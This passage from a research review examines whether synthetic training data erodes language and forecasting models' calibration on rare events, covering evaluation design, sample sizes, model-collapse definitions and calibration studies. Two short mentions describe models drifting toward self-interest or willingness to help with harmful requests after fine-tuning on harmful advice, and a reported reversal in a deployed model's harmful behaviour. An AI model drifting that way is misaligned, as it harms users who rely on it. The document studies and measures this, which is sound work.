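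On 940 questions with true probabilities of up to 5%, every model overestimated the risk on average. The true average was 1.5%, while the models' averages ranged from 5% to 30%, giving occurrence ratios between 0.3 and 0.05. More capable models overestimated less, but none beat a constant forecast of 5%. In a strategy game, the models' averages ranged from 13% to 34%, compared with a true figure of 2%.

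The selection of questions probably exaggerates this result. Lee and colleagues chose the questions by their true probabilities, which depend on details of the game that the written report omits. Suppose half of all cities with a given report face a 1% risk and half face 9%. The best forecast from the report is 5% for every city, but the test includes only the 1% cities, so the forecast looks five times too high. A fairer benchmark is to forecast the average rate of the same event in other cities. Sixteen of the 24 models beat this benchmark, and eight did worse.

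A model may also give rare events low probabilities because it tends to give low probabilities to all events. In the strategy game, the models that gave the lowest probabilities to rare events also gave the lowest to more likely ones, and all of them gave far too low a probability to events that were almost certain. An evaluator who looked only at the rare events would have mistaken this tendency for forecasting skill.

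The same models can overestimate the probability of named disasters and underestimate how far a measurement will rise. Lee and colleagues asked for a level that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded that level 56% of the time on average. In a separate test on historical US measles data, outcomes exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks.

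These results don't extend to 1-in-1,000 events. An event that rare can easily be absent from all 1,000 replays, and the tail test left out events that never appeared. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the models might have done better with more reasoning.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the same institute, found a different error in series with accelerating growth that may suddenly change course, such as epidemics and housing prices. More capable models raised their high-end forecasts to follow the growth, and these forecasts performed badly. Scores based on a single threshold did not capture this error and ranked the more capable models higher, while a score that included the whole tail ranked them lower on the same forecasts.

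## Tracking tail calibration from one model to the next

Testing one model can show that it underestimates the probability of a rare event, but not whether the error is growing or where it came from. To find out, an evaluator has to repeat the same test on a series of models and compare the results with those from a second series trained without synthetic data.

### The anchor set and the control series

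The test uses an anchor set, a fixed set of real cases that no model in either series trains on. *Continual Calibration* (2026), a study of repeated fine-tuning, explains why it should stay fixed. Let F_k(P) be the k-th model's result on data P. Then

|F_1(P_1) − F_k(P_k)| ≤ |F_1(P_1) − F_k(P_1)| + |F_k(P_1) − F_k(P_k)|

The first term on the right is model drift and the second is data drift. Evaluating every model on the same data makes the second term zero. If a manufacturer redesigned a part and a fault became less common, an evaluator who collected new reports for each model could mistake the drop in faults for a change in the model.

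The evaluator then groups the rare events by true frequency, for example around 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The grouping and the scoring must use separate data. Suppose 10,000 events are each expected once in the anchor set. By chance, about 2,600 of them will occur at least twice, and those will occur 2.4 times on average. If the evaluator used the same counts to pick out the more common events and to score the model, a perfectly calibrated model would seem to underestimate those events by a factor of 2.4.

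The prompts and settings must also stay the same. When Lee and colleagues asked models about rare disasters in a city simulation, the size of the overestimate depended on details of how they asked. Rounding can hide changes too. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the starting model gave 283 of the 600 exam answers a confidence of at least 0.999999, so the researchers stored exact log-probabilities to avoid ties.

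*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much one setting can affect a model's measured behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested whether the model became more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

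Kaplan's checks on the test would work for rare events, though he did not study calibration. He compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and states how large a change the test could have missed. He also creates changes of known strength. To do the same for rare events, a developer could delete a quarter or half of the reports that mention a fault, train a model on the rest, and see whether the test detects the difference.

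The control series is necessary because successive models differ in many ways besides their synthetic data. For example, more capable models overestimated rare disasters less in the city simulation but gave higher high-end forecasts for growing epidemics in *Is Capability a Liability?* The control models should go through the same changes in size, design and later training. If a fault falls to 60% of its original frequency in the main series and to 80% in the control series, synthetic data accounts for a fall to 75% (0.60 / 0.80).

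The developer also has to decide what replaces the synthetic data. Repeating human text keeps the amount of training equal, but repetition also affects the model. Sumit and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of the amount of training by training one model once on every answer and another twice on half of them. Both took the same number of training steps, but the first kept 94% of its entropy per round and the second kept 88%. Leaving the synthetic data out without replacing it tests instead whether adding it to the available human data does harm.

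One model per round may not be enough, because copies that differ only in their random starting points can vary widely in tail calibration, as they did in the British wind forecasts. If copies typically differ by 20% in the probability they assign to a rare event, detecting a 5% difference between two versions would take about 240 copies of each, however large the anchor set. Detecting a 40% difference would take about three. In practice, only small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly, so the developer has to assume that large ones behave similarly.

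### How much data a comparison needs

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, and each round lowers the probability the model assigns to it by 5%. The table shows how many cases are needed to detect the drop at 5% significance and 80% power, as before.

| Loss | Real cases, to test a stated probability | Generated reports, to compare a model with the known original frequency | Generated reports per model, to compare two models |
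|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (one round) | 3.0 million | 3.1 million | 6.1 million |
| 14% (three rounds) | 350,000 | 370,000 | 720,000 |
| 40% (ten rounds) | 35,000 | 43,000 | 78,000 |

At the original frequency, 3.1 million reports would mention the fault about 3,100 times, while 35,000 real cases would include it about 35 times. The difference is so large because the number of cases needed falls roughly with the square of the loss.

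A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could therefore find no significant change ten times in a row while the event loses 40% of its frequency. With 35,000 real cases, a test would detect a 5% loss only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. The developer should always compare each model with the original frequency.

If both models state their probabilities directly, the evaluator can see a 5% change without waiting for the event to happen. The evaluator still needs real cases to find out which model is closer to the truth.

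The evaluator should also record the first model's error. If that model overestimated the fault's frequency, a lower estimate from the next model would look like an improvement when tested only against real cases, but further decreases from model to model would eventually make the estimate too low.

The same thing happened to ECE in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, because their first model was far too confident. Replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers lowered the model's ordinary ECE by 0.072 over five rounds. Relative to a calibrated starting point, however, the model had become seriously underconfident. Du and colleagues recommend monitoring calibration when training on synthetic data, but a falling ECE does not prove that nothing has gone wrong.

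### Pooling and what it hides

Pooling many rare events makes small losses easier to detect. If a maintenance report can mention any of 1,000 faults, each appearing in 1 of every 1,000 reports, then 3,000 reports contain about 3,000 mentions in total. That is enough to detect a 5% loss if all the faults lose about 5%.

If half of the probabilities fall by 40% and the other half rise by 40%, the total doesn't change. The evaluator can look for such errors by calculating, for each fault,

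(O − E)² / E

where O is the number of times it occurred and E is the number the model's forecasts implied. The average over all faults should be about 1 if the forecasts are right. With three real occurrences per fault, it would be about 1.8 in this example, far more than chance could explain. But if the errors were 5% in each direction, the average would be 1.01, which could easily be chance.

Pooling different kinds of behavior can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behavior, and the overall score did not change even though two of the dimensions clearly shifted.

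Categories can hide losses in the same way. In the clothing-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the added noise raised the share of synthetic images classified as bags by an average of 2.3 percentage points per round but lowered the share showing typical bags by 3.7 points.

### Falling entropy as a warning

Because counting rare events takes so much data, a cheaper warning signal would be useful. Zhang's *Silent Collapse* proposes two main candidates. Anchor entropy is the average uncertainty of a model's predictions on a fixed set of inputs. Representation drift measures how far the model's internal representation of those inputs moves from one round to the next:

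S = ‖z_g − z_(g−1)‖² / ‖z_(g−1)‖²

Here z_g is the representation in round g, averaged over the anchor inputs. Zhang smooths S over several rounds and treats a decline as a warning. But a healthy model that had little left to learn would also change less from round to round.

Zhang trained small language models on synthetic children's stories over repeated rounds, in five runs. The warning of collapse came when anchor entropy fell below half its starting value or, in ambiguous cases, when either entropy or drift met its criterion. A model counted as collapsed once its perplexity rose above five times its best earlier value and stayed there. The median warning came in round 4 and the median collapse in round 6.

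The paper reports that the warning came before collapse in all five runs, but its own figures contradict this. The upper quartile is round 6 for both the warning and collapse. By the usual definition of a quartile, at least two warnings came in round 6 or later and at most one collapse came after round 6, so at least one run had no advance warning.

The GPT-2 experiment allows a closer check, which is to compare log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) with entropy, an approach suggested by the entropy calibration measure of Cao and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because Zhang measured entropy on the anchor inputs and perplexity on validation text, but log loss and entropy start out nearly equal.

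| Round | Entropy, no human text | Log loss, no human text | Entropy, 10% human text | Log loss, 10% human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 3.25 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 1.69 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.91 | 1.79 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 5.34 | 2.21 | 3.39 |

Without human text, entropy first fell below half its starting value in round 4. Perplexity was already 50 by then, more than double its best value of 23, but it didn't pass Zhang's fivefold threshold for collapse until round 7. Entropy's apparent three-round lead therefore depends on how high Zhang sets that threshold.

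With 10% human text, the warning of collapse came two rounds earlier, but that model never collapsed. It was probably overconfident, though, since its entropy stayed well below its log loss throughout. In the run without human text, a gap between entropy and log loss appeared in the first round, while perplexity was still improving. Comparing the two would therefore have given an earlier warning than watching either alone.

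Zhang's evidence is weakest for the signals most directly related to rare events. The paper gives no values for rare-token mass, the total probability of rare tokens. Tail coverage, which measures how much of the low-probability range the model retains, shrank only in some settings. In the 25-round image experiment, entropy changed before ECE did, which is unsurprising because training on sharpened labels lowers entropy directly.

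A model can also lose particular rare events while its entropy stays nearly the same. Halving the probability of one 1-in-1,000 event changes entropy by less than 0.004, while the GPT-2 warning required a fall of 1.74.

### Recovery with real data

Zhang also tested whether models become harder to repair. He took the models from four rounds of one children's-story run and continued training them with different amounts of real data. The table gives their perplexity afterward, where lower is better.

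| Starting round | 0.5% real data, 400 steps | 2% real data, 800 steps | 10% real data, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

Zhang concludes that recovery becomes harder before the damage is visible. But in this run, recovery was easier from round 4 than from round 2, and became harder only at round 6, when a typical run had already collapsed. With 10% real data, the starting round made little difference. The amount of training increased with the share of real data, so the effect of each is unclear. Perplexity also cannot show whether lost rare events came back.

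Zhang's remedy reduces the influence of synthetic data when the warning signals worsen. It prevented collapse, with a final perplexity of 11.9. But applying the same adjustments in random order gave 11.6, and a constant setting with the same average influence gave 10.9. The benefit seems to have come from relying less on synthetic data, not from responding to the signals. A developer wouldn't know the right constant in advance, as Zhang points out, but a cautious guess might do just as well.

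### Forecasting several rounds from one

Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang) tried to forecast the risk that a rare group's typical members would fall below half their true share after six rounds. "Calibration" in their title means fitting the forecasting method to data, not checking a model's stated probabilities.

They first ran a few short chains of models and saved outputs from several rounds. From these outputs and real data, they built many training sets with a known number of rare examples. They trained a new model on each set for one round, then measured how often it produced the rare group and its typical members. This gave them a table P_t of the chances that a training set with x rare examples leads to one with y in the next round. The six-round risk is then

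R = μ P_0 P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4 P_5 h

where μ gives the probabilities of the possible starting counts, and h gives the chance of failure for each final count. The method isn't based purely on one round, because the short chains ran as far as round 5.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full chains that tested them. They used ten kinds of generative model on simple two-dimensional data, including diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. For nine of the ten, the forecasts' average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. In one test of a diffusion model, a rare group made up 5% of the real data, and 40 of the 128 training examples per round were real. The forecast risk was 25.6% and the observed risk was 26.4%.

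The exception was a standard version of DDIM, a faster way to generate data from a diffusion model, which had an average forecast error of 16.4 points. Its outputs kept changing in a way that the one-round measurements did not capture, and by round 6, 47% of its outputs on the rare side were outliers. The error fell to 4.9 points with a modified version that produced far fewer outliers.

The researchers then developed a check for this problem, based on changes between rounds 3 and 5. The check classified four of five other kinds of model as stable, but only two of those four met all the criteria for a successful forecast, and the other two narrowly missed. All five had average errors below 6 points. The check can therefore detect large failures, but it requires running several rounds, which the method is meant to avoid.

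Forecasts made for one process also don't hold for a different one. In the clothing experiment, measurements made without added noise implied a risk of 8.8% in a setting with noise, but the observed risk was 35.4%. A developer who changed the temperature or filter would probably need new measurements too.

The method takes less compute than running many full chains, but still a lot. On clothing images without noise, its average error was 4.0 points after about 5,700 training runs, compared with 6.4 points after 18,800 runs for a method that interpolated between full chains. The datasets were so small that only about one in eight would contain a 1-in-1,000 event, and all the rare groups in the study were more common than 1 in 1,000.

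Small errors in a one-round measurement also compound. If each round preserves between 93% and 97% of an event's frequency, between 48% and 74% will remain after ten rounds. Even that precision in the one-round measurement would require about 9,000 occurrences of the event.

### Contaminated tests

An anchor set becomes misleading if its cases leak into the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes training small language models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Almost all the contaminated models reached a lower loss on the test than the fitted trend predicted for clean models of any size. The advantage grew with model size. A model that has memorized the rare cases in an anchor set could give them high probabilities while underestimating the probability of similar new cases.

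Developers usually look for leaked test items by searching for identical sequences of words. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, 0.057% of documents in rephrased web text shared a ten-word sequence with a test. But as *SHELF* (2026) notes, this kind of search can miss rewritten test items. The low figure is therefore less reassuring for synthetic data, much of which is rewritten text.

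Keeping the anchor set private reduces the risk. An evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send the cases to the model's provider, but can withhold the outcomes.

The anchor set may also contain synthetic cases. Suppose half of its reports come from a model that mentions a fault half as often as it occurs. The fault then appears in the anchor set at 75% of its true frequency, and a model that predicts it at that reduced rate looks perfectly calibrated. Much published text is now partly human and partly AI-written, as Wang and colleagues note, so it may be impossible to separate human reports from synthetic ones.

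Screening for synthetic text can wrongly flag clean documents. The screen proposed by Myakala and colleagues compares a collection's vocabulary, rare word sequences and predictability with those of older human text. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of clean imitation legal and clinical documents. A threshold based on a separate sample reduced this to about 4%. In an anchor set, wrongly rejecting unusual real records would remove the cases that matter most.

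Real data from before generative AI avoids this problem but goes out of date. It can still show whether a model is drifting, but not whether its probabilities fit current conditions.

### Unknown frequencies and undisclosed data

For many rare events, nobody knows the true frequency. Three occurrences in 3,000 cases are consistent with any rate from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. An evaluator can still measure whether a later model gives the event a lower probability than an earlier one, but can't tell whether the change is an improvement.

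Simulations and artificial languages with known probabilities avoid this difficulty. Lee and colleagues could replay ten years of their city game in about 0.11 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, the 35,000 replays needed to detect a 40% error in a 1-in-1,000 forecast would take about an hour, and the 3 million needed for a 5% error about four days. They used only 1,000 replays per starting point, so more replays could test much rarer events. But the results would apply only to the simulated city, and a model could get worse at forecasting real rare events without getting worse at forecasting the game.

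Outside evaluators can measure drift in a commercial model but usually can't find its cause, because they don't know how much of the training data is synthetic and can't train a control series. A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

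Developers can keep old models, record the synthetic share of each training mix, and train small control models. Outside evaluators need at least continued access to fixed versions of the older models so that they can test those models on rare events they add to the anchor set later.

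## How fast the drift goes, and whether current models show it

In some retraining experiments, models lost most of the variety in their output within a few rounds, yet models trained on trillions of synthetic tokens are in everyday use. Part of the explanation is that "collapse" has several meanings, and a model can avoid collapse in most of these senses while its estimates for rare events get worse.

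### The case for slow drift

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular claim that synthetic data will make future models useless misreads the research. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, sometimes several in the same paper. The right-hand column of the table applies each definition to an invented case in which a 1-in-1,000 event becomes ten times rarer in a model's output and little else changes.

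| Definition of collapse | Does the invented case count? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average test loss | No |
| Any rise in average test loss | Yes, but the rise may be too small to measure |
| Average test loss that grows without limit over the rounds | Only if the event keeps getting rarer |
| Variance that shrinks toward zero | No |
| A change in how fast loss falls with more data | Not for one event, but possibly for many |
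| Distinct groups in the real data that disappear or merge | Only if the event forms a group of its own |
| Real tail data that disappears | Yes |
| False data that the real distribution would not produce | No |

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same figure because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, the distance between generated and real photographs of faces doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that ran it treated any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the word only for error that grows without limit, so they took the plateau as evidence that collapse had not happened.

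A dramatic result can also have little to do with the tails. When a learner repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples, the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders from its original value. The tails also shrink, but their shrinking doesn't cause this growth.

They then judge each experiment by how closely it matches the way large developers train models on web data. They expect computing power, the amount of data and its quality to keep rising, and synthetic data to accumulate alongside human data while the human share falls. On this view, replacement experiments are a poor guide, because developers don't discard the existing web data after training a model. The medical experiments that failed within four rounds replaced all the real text, and the rapid failures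 that Barzilai and Shamir constructed under accumulation required artificial families of models.

Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the papers by how realistic they are and made a forecast based on judgment rather than calculation. They forecast that average loss will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, but they expect models to lose some real tail data and say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

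Their argument is convincing for average performance but weaker for rare events, partly because their reasons for optimism include better filtering, which can remove valid rare cases. They also focus on synthetic text that spreads across the web, whereas the K2 Team commissioned trillions of synthetic tokens for a single corpus. Keeping the old web data doesn't determine which cases those synthetic tokens cover.

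### Checking the time to total collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse, where only one outcome is left, would take in the simplest model. In this model, a learner draws D examples, copies their frequencies and repeats. They give the expected number of rounds as proportional to D × H, where H is the entropy of the starting distribution, or D × log N for N equally likely outcomes.

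For two outcomes with probabilities x and 1 − x, the standard approximation from population genetics agrees:

expected rounds ≈ 2D × H, where H = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

Two equally likely outcomes therefore last about 1.39D rounds. The formula is wrong for more than two outcomes, as we can see by tracing examples back to their sources.

Each example in a round is a copy of a random example from the round before, so any two examples have the same source with probability 1/D. Suppose that all the examples in today's dataset descend from k examples in some earlier round. Those k form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so we have to go back about 2D / (k(k − 1)) more rounds before two of them share a source. Adding up these waiting times gives

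Σ_{k=2}^{D} 2D / (k(k − 1)) = 2D × (1 − 1/D) ≈ 2D

After about 2D rounds on average, every example descends from a single original one, so they all show the same outcome. This limit doesn't depend on the number of outcomes at the start. Collapse can come sooner if the remaining ancestors happen to show the same outcome. Counting these earlier collapses, the average for N equally likely starting outcomes is about 2D × (N − 1) × ln(N / (N − 1)) rounds.

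| Equally likely outcomes (N) | Expected rounds to total collapse | D × log N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39D | 0.69D |
| 10 | 1.90D | 2.30D |
| 100 | 1.99D | 4.61D |
| 50,000 | 2.00D | 10.8D |

With 50,000 outcomes, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, D × log N is more than five times too high. Doubling it to match the two-outcome case makes it more than ten times too high.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens of available text. With that many independent examples per round, total collapse would take about two quadrillion rounds, even after the correction. They are right that it is no practical threat, at least in this model.

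They go further and write that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. How soon people notice depends on what they look at. In the sum above, the last step, from two ancestors to one, takes D rounds, or half the total. The rare outcomes vanish long before then. By the earlier estimate, an event with ten original occurrences has an even chance of surviving about 27 rounds, whether D is a million or a quadrillion.

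Converting rounds into years requires guessing how often they happen. If each took six months, 27 rounds would take more than 13 years and ten rounds would take five. Over those five years, the frequency of a rare event that every model underweights by 5% would fall by 14% to 40%, depending on how the developer mixes old and new data. These losses depend heavily on the assumed 5%, and experiments so far haven't established that figure for a large commercial model.

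### Small changes to many rare events

Drift is diffuse when the probabilities of many rare events change slightly, some rising and others falling. Chance errors produce this pattern, but a biased filter usually doesn't, because it lowers the frequency of most cases it is biased against.

Suppose a model assigns the right probabilities to 50,000 rare events, each occurring in one case in a million, so that together they occur in 5% of cases. After some rounds of training on synthetic data, a later model underestimates half of these probabilities by 40% and overestimates the other half by 40%, which leaves the total at 5%. A benchmark of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 of these events, nearly all different. Both models would choose the same most likely answer in every case, so their accuracy would be the same.

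The log score does change, but only by 0.0044 nats per case on average. Detecting this by comparing the two models' log scores case by case would take about 3,900 cases, at 5% significance and 80% power. If the errors were 5% in each direction, it would take about 250,000. An accuracy benchmark can therefore miss diffuse drift that is still measurable.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two models agree about everything else. Real successor models differ in many other ways, and a slight improvement on common cases would easily outweigh a loss of 0.0044.

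The harm is just as scattered. A hospital might rely on the estimates for a few hundred of these events and an insurer on a different few hundred. Each would have some estimates that are too high and others that are too low, but neither would have enough cases to notice. With 5% of all cases affected, the total harm could still be large.

### When models make the same errors

If different models make independent errors, users have some protection, since one model may retain an event that another has lost. An event that occurs once in the original data has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. The chance that ten independent lines of models all lose it is 17%. If the ten lines all train on the same synthetic data, the chance is still 84%.

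Partial overlap matters too. If M models each have a typical error of σ, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average forecast is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

If ten models each have a typical error of 100%, averaging them reduces the error to 32% when their errors are independent, but only to 74% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and to 95% at a correlation of 0.9.

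Different models' errors on rare events are probably somewhat correlated, because developers share public collections of synthetic text and Qwen3 models generated text for both the K2 Team and NVIDIA. If a Qwen3 model seldom generates text about some kind of accident, several later models from different companies may all underestimate how often it happens. Developers who generate text separately can also introduce the same bias by using similar truncation settings or filters. Comparing such models with one another would be misleading, because their agreement would look like evidence that their estimates are correct.

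Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a more varied group of models degrades less. They divided 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2. In each round, every copy trained on its share and wrote continuations of real passages. The researchers then pooled the continuations, shuffled them and divided them among the copies for the next round. The total amount of data stayed the same however many copies there were.

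The single model started with the lowest perplexity on real text but quickly got worse. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best for both designs. The group of sixteen started badly because each copy had so little data, but it improved over the rounds. Larger models and more data made the single model's decline steeper. Dividing the data still helped when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the synthetic text with real text in every round.

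These results fit the worry about a few dominant models, but some of them have a simpler explanation. Each of the sixteen copies trained on a sixteenth of the data, so it took far fewer training steps per round than the single model, and it may have declined more slowly partly for that reason.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare events, since it measured performance only by perplexity. For learners that only count, dividing the data does not change how much is lost by chance. Suppose the pooled text mentions an accident three times. In the next round, the group will mention it three times on average, with practically the same random variation, whether one copy saw all three mentions or three copies saw one each. A varied group would protect rare events only if its members added independent data or had different biases. The copies in this experiment all began as the same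 pretrained model, so they probably differed less than models that developers build separately.

### Recent image models are often underconfident

If synthetic data had already made models overconfident in general, calibration tests of recent models might show it. The results are mixed, and most of the tests don't cover rare events.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent models were more accurate but tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Adjusting a single temperature reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

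The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in recent models is evidence against a general rule that newer models are more overconfident. It isn't evidence about synthetic data, because these models learned from larger versions of ImageNet, whose images come from the web, not from image generators. Hekler and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including model design, the amount and variety of pretraining data, and training methods that discourage extreme predictions, but they did not try to separate the effects of each.

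They also did not test the tail, because their measure uses only the probability of the most likely label. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 77%, which leaves a total of 23% for the other 999 labels when they should have had 14%. That total was too high, but an individual label could still have had far too low a probability.

The pattern also depends on the task and the training method. Once the models were adapted to four kinds of medical image, higher accuracy no longer went with worse calibration, and both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. An earlier comparison, *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), found that models trained on labeled images were slightly underconfident, while CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, were overconfident. Both groups included ConvNeXt and Vision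 Transformer models, so architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Time-series models do well near the center

Forecasting models are a better place to look for tail errors, because they predict a range of outcomes. A 10% quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time. In *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on data that included product reviews, blood glucose, heart rates and crime reports. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, they measured the gap between the stated percentage and the share of outcomes that fell below the quantile.

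On five of the six datasets, the foundation models' average gap was between 1 and 8 percentage points, compared with 6 to 20 points for two conventional forecasting methods. The foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. On the sixth dataset, which covered monthly patent filings, they were overconfident, with gaps of 15 to 26 points.

Adler and colleagues think the good results come from the training objective, which directly rewards accurate quantiles. Language models mostly learn from a single recorded continuation, so the finding may not apply to them. Adler and colleagues also don't report how much synthetic data the five models trained on, so the good calibration could mean either that synthetic data did no harm or that the models trained on little of it.

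All the models that had to use their own forecasts as input became overconfident at long range. To predict 256 steps ahead, a model that forecasts 16 steps at a time has to add its own predictions to the observed data 15 times. Forecasting fewer steps at a time made the problem worse. With one method, when models forecast 16 or 32 steps at a time, their prediction intervals often covered at least 15 percentage points fewer of the actual values than they should have. No training takes place here, but the cause resembles the one in training on synthetic records, since the model treats an uncertain prediction as an observation.

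The most extreme quantiles in the study were 10% and 90%. An outcome beyond one of these happens one time in ten, so the test doesn't cover rare events. Adler and colleagues recommend testing at 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Tests at the 1% level

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models and finds that pooling forecasts for the near and distant future, as Adler and colleagues did, hides errors that cancel each other out. Measuring each forecast distance separately raised the average gap by 40%. For four of the models, the researchers also tested further into the tail, at the 5% and 1% quantiles. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

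| Quantile | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |

The paper concludes that the errors of the two better models shrink toward the tail, which is true in percentage points but not relative to the stated probability. The gap is about half the stated probability at the 10% quantile and equal to it at the 1% quantile. A one-point gap at the 1% quantile could mean that the extreme outcome never happened or that it happened twice as often as forecast.

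The gap could also be mostly noise, because some of the datasets may have had as few as 50 forecasts to check. With 50 independent forecasts, even a perfect 1% quantile would show an average gap of about 1.2 points, since the only possible results are 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. So the test can't show whether Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 are well calibrated at this level.

The other two models clearly failed. The gaps are so large that outcomes must have fallen below the 1% quantile at least 12% of the time for Chronos-T5-Small and at least 14% of the time for Sundial. Both models were severely overconfident, with occurrence ratios above 10.

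Correcting a model can also make its extreme quantiles less accurate. When the researchers corrected the four models using only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, a common method increased the average gap at the 1% quantile from 7.7 to 10.3 points. Including the extreme quantiles in the correction reduced the gap to 1.9 points.

Averages over time can also hide errors. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* reports that several models' prediction intervals were too narrow in volatile periods, although their average coverage was close to the stated level. In finance, large losses tend to occur in those periods.

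*Finite-Sample Precision Limits for Expected Shortfall Forecast Comparisons* (2026) tested three foundation models and a conventional statistical model on daily returns for 24 assets, including share indices, bonds, commodities and currencies. Each model forecast a daily loss that should be exceeded only 1% of the time. Losses exceeded Chronos-Small's forecast on about 37% of days. If its forecasts were bell curves with the right center, that rate would imply a spread about a seventh of the true one.

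The rest of the study is harder to interpret. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of asset and model passed a standard test of whether the 1% loss level was exceeded at the right rate. The foundation models passed in 11 of 72 combinations, and the conventional model, which was fitted to past returns, passed in only 1 of 24. Because the conventional model failed more often, failing this test isn't a sign of damage from synthetic data. Many of the assets had at least 20 years of daily data, so the test could reject even fairly small errors in either direction.

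For two of the foundation models, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0, the researchers also fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the model's output and read the extreme losses from that curve, so the results for these two models partly measure how well the curve fits. The paper is mainly about another difficulty, which is that a 250-day window contains only about six of the worst 2.5% of days. When models were compared by how much correction their forecasts of average loss on such days needed, about a fifth of the differences were too small to be meaningful.

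### No clean comparison between successive models

The Chronos models are the closest thing to a series in which one could look for drift. The average gap for quantiles from 10% to 90%, with all forecast distances pooled, was 10.2 points for Chronos-T5-Base, 5.1 for its successor Chronos-Bolt-Base and 6.4 for the later Chronos-2. The tail improved greatly between the older and newer models, with the gap at the 1% quantile falling from 13.3 points for the small version of Chronos-T5 to 1.0 for Chronos-2.

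However, the developers also changed how the models express uncertainty. Chronos-T5 divides the possible values into a fixed set of tokens and generates them one at a time, like a language model, while the two later models predict quantiles directly. This change could account for the whole improvement, and could also hide a smaller loss caused by changes in the training data.

Results from language models are no easier to interpret. In the city simulation by Lee and colleagues, the models overestimated the risk of named disasters, whereas one would expect them to underestimate it if they had simply lost the tail of the distribution. But that test, too, compared models that differ in many ways besides their synthetic data.

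The studies of image and time-series models show that recent foundation models aren't all overconfident and that a newer model can be better calibrated than an older one. They can't show whether synthetic data improved or damaged any of these models, because none compares successive models that differ only in their synthetic training data. None of the forecasting tests went beyond the 1% level, so a model's predicted frequency for a 1-in-1,000 event could have fallen by 40% without the tests detecting it.
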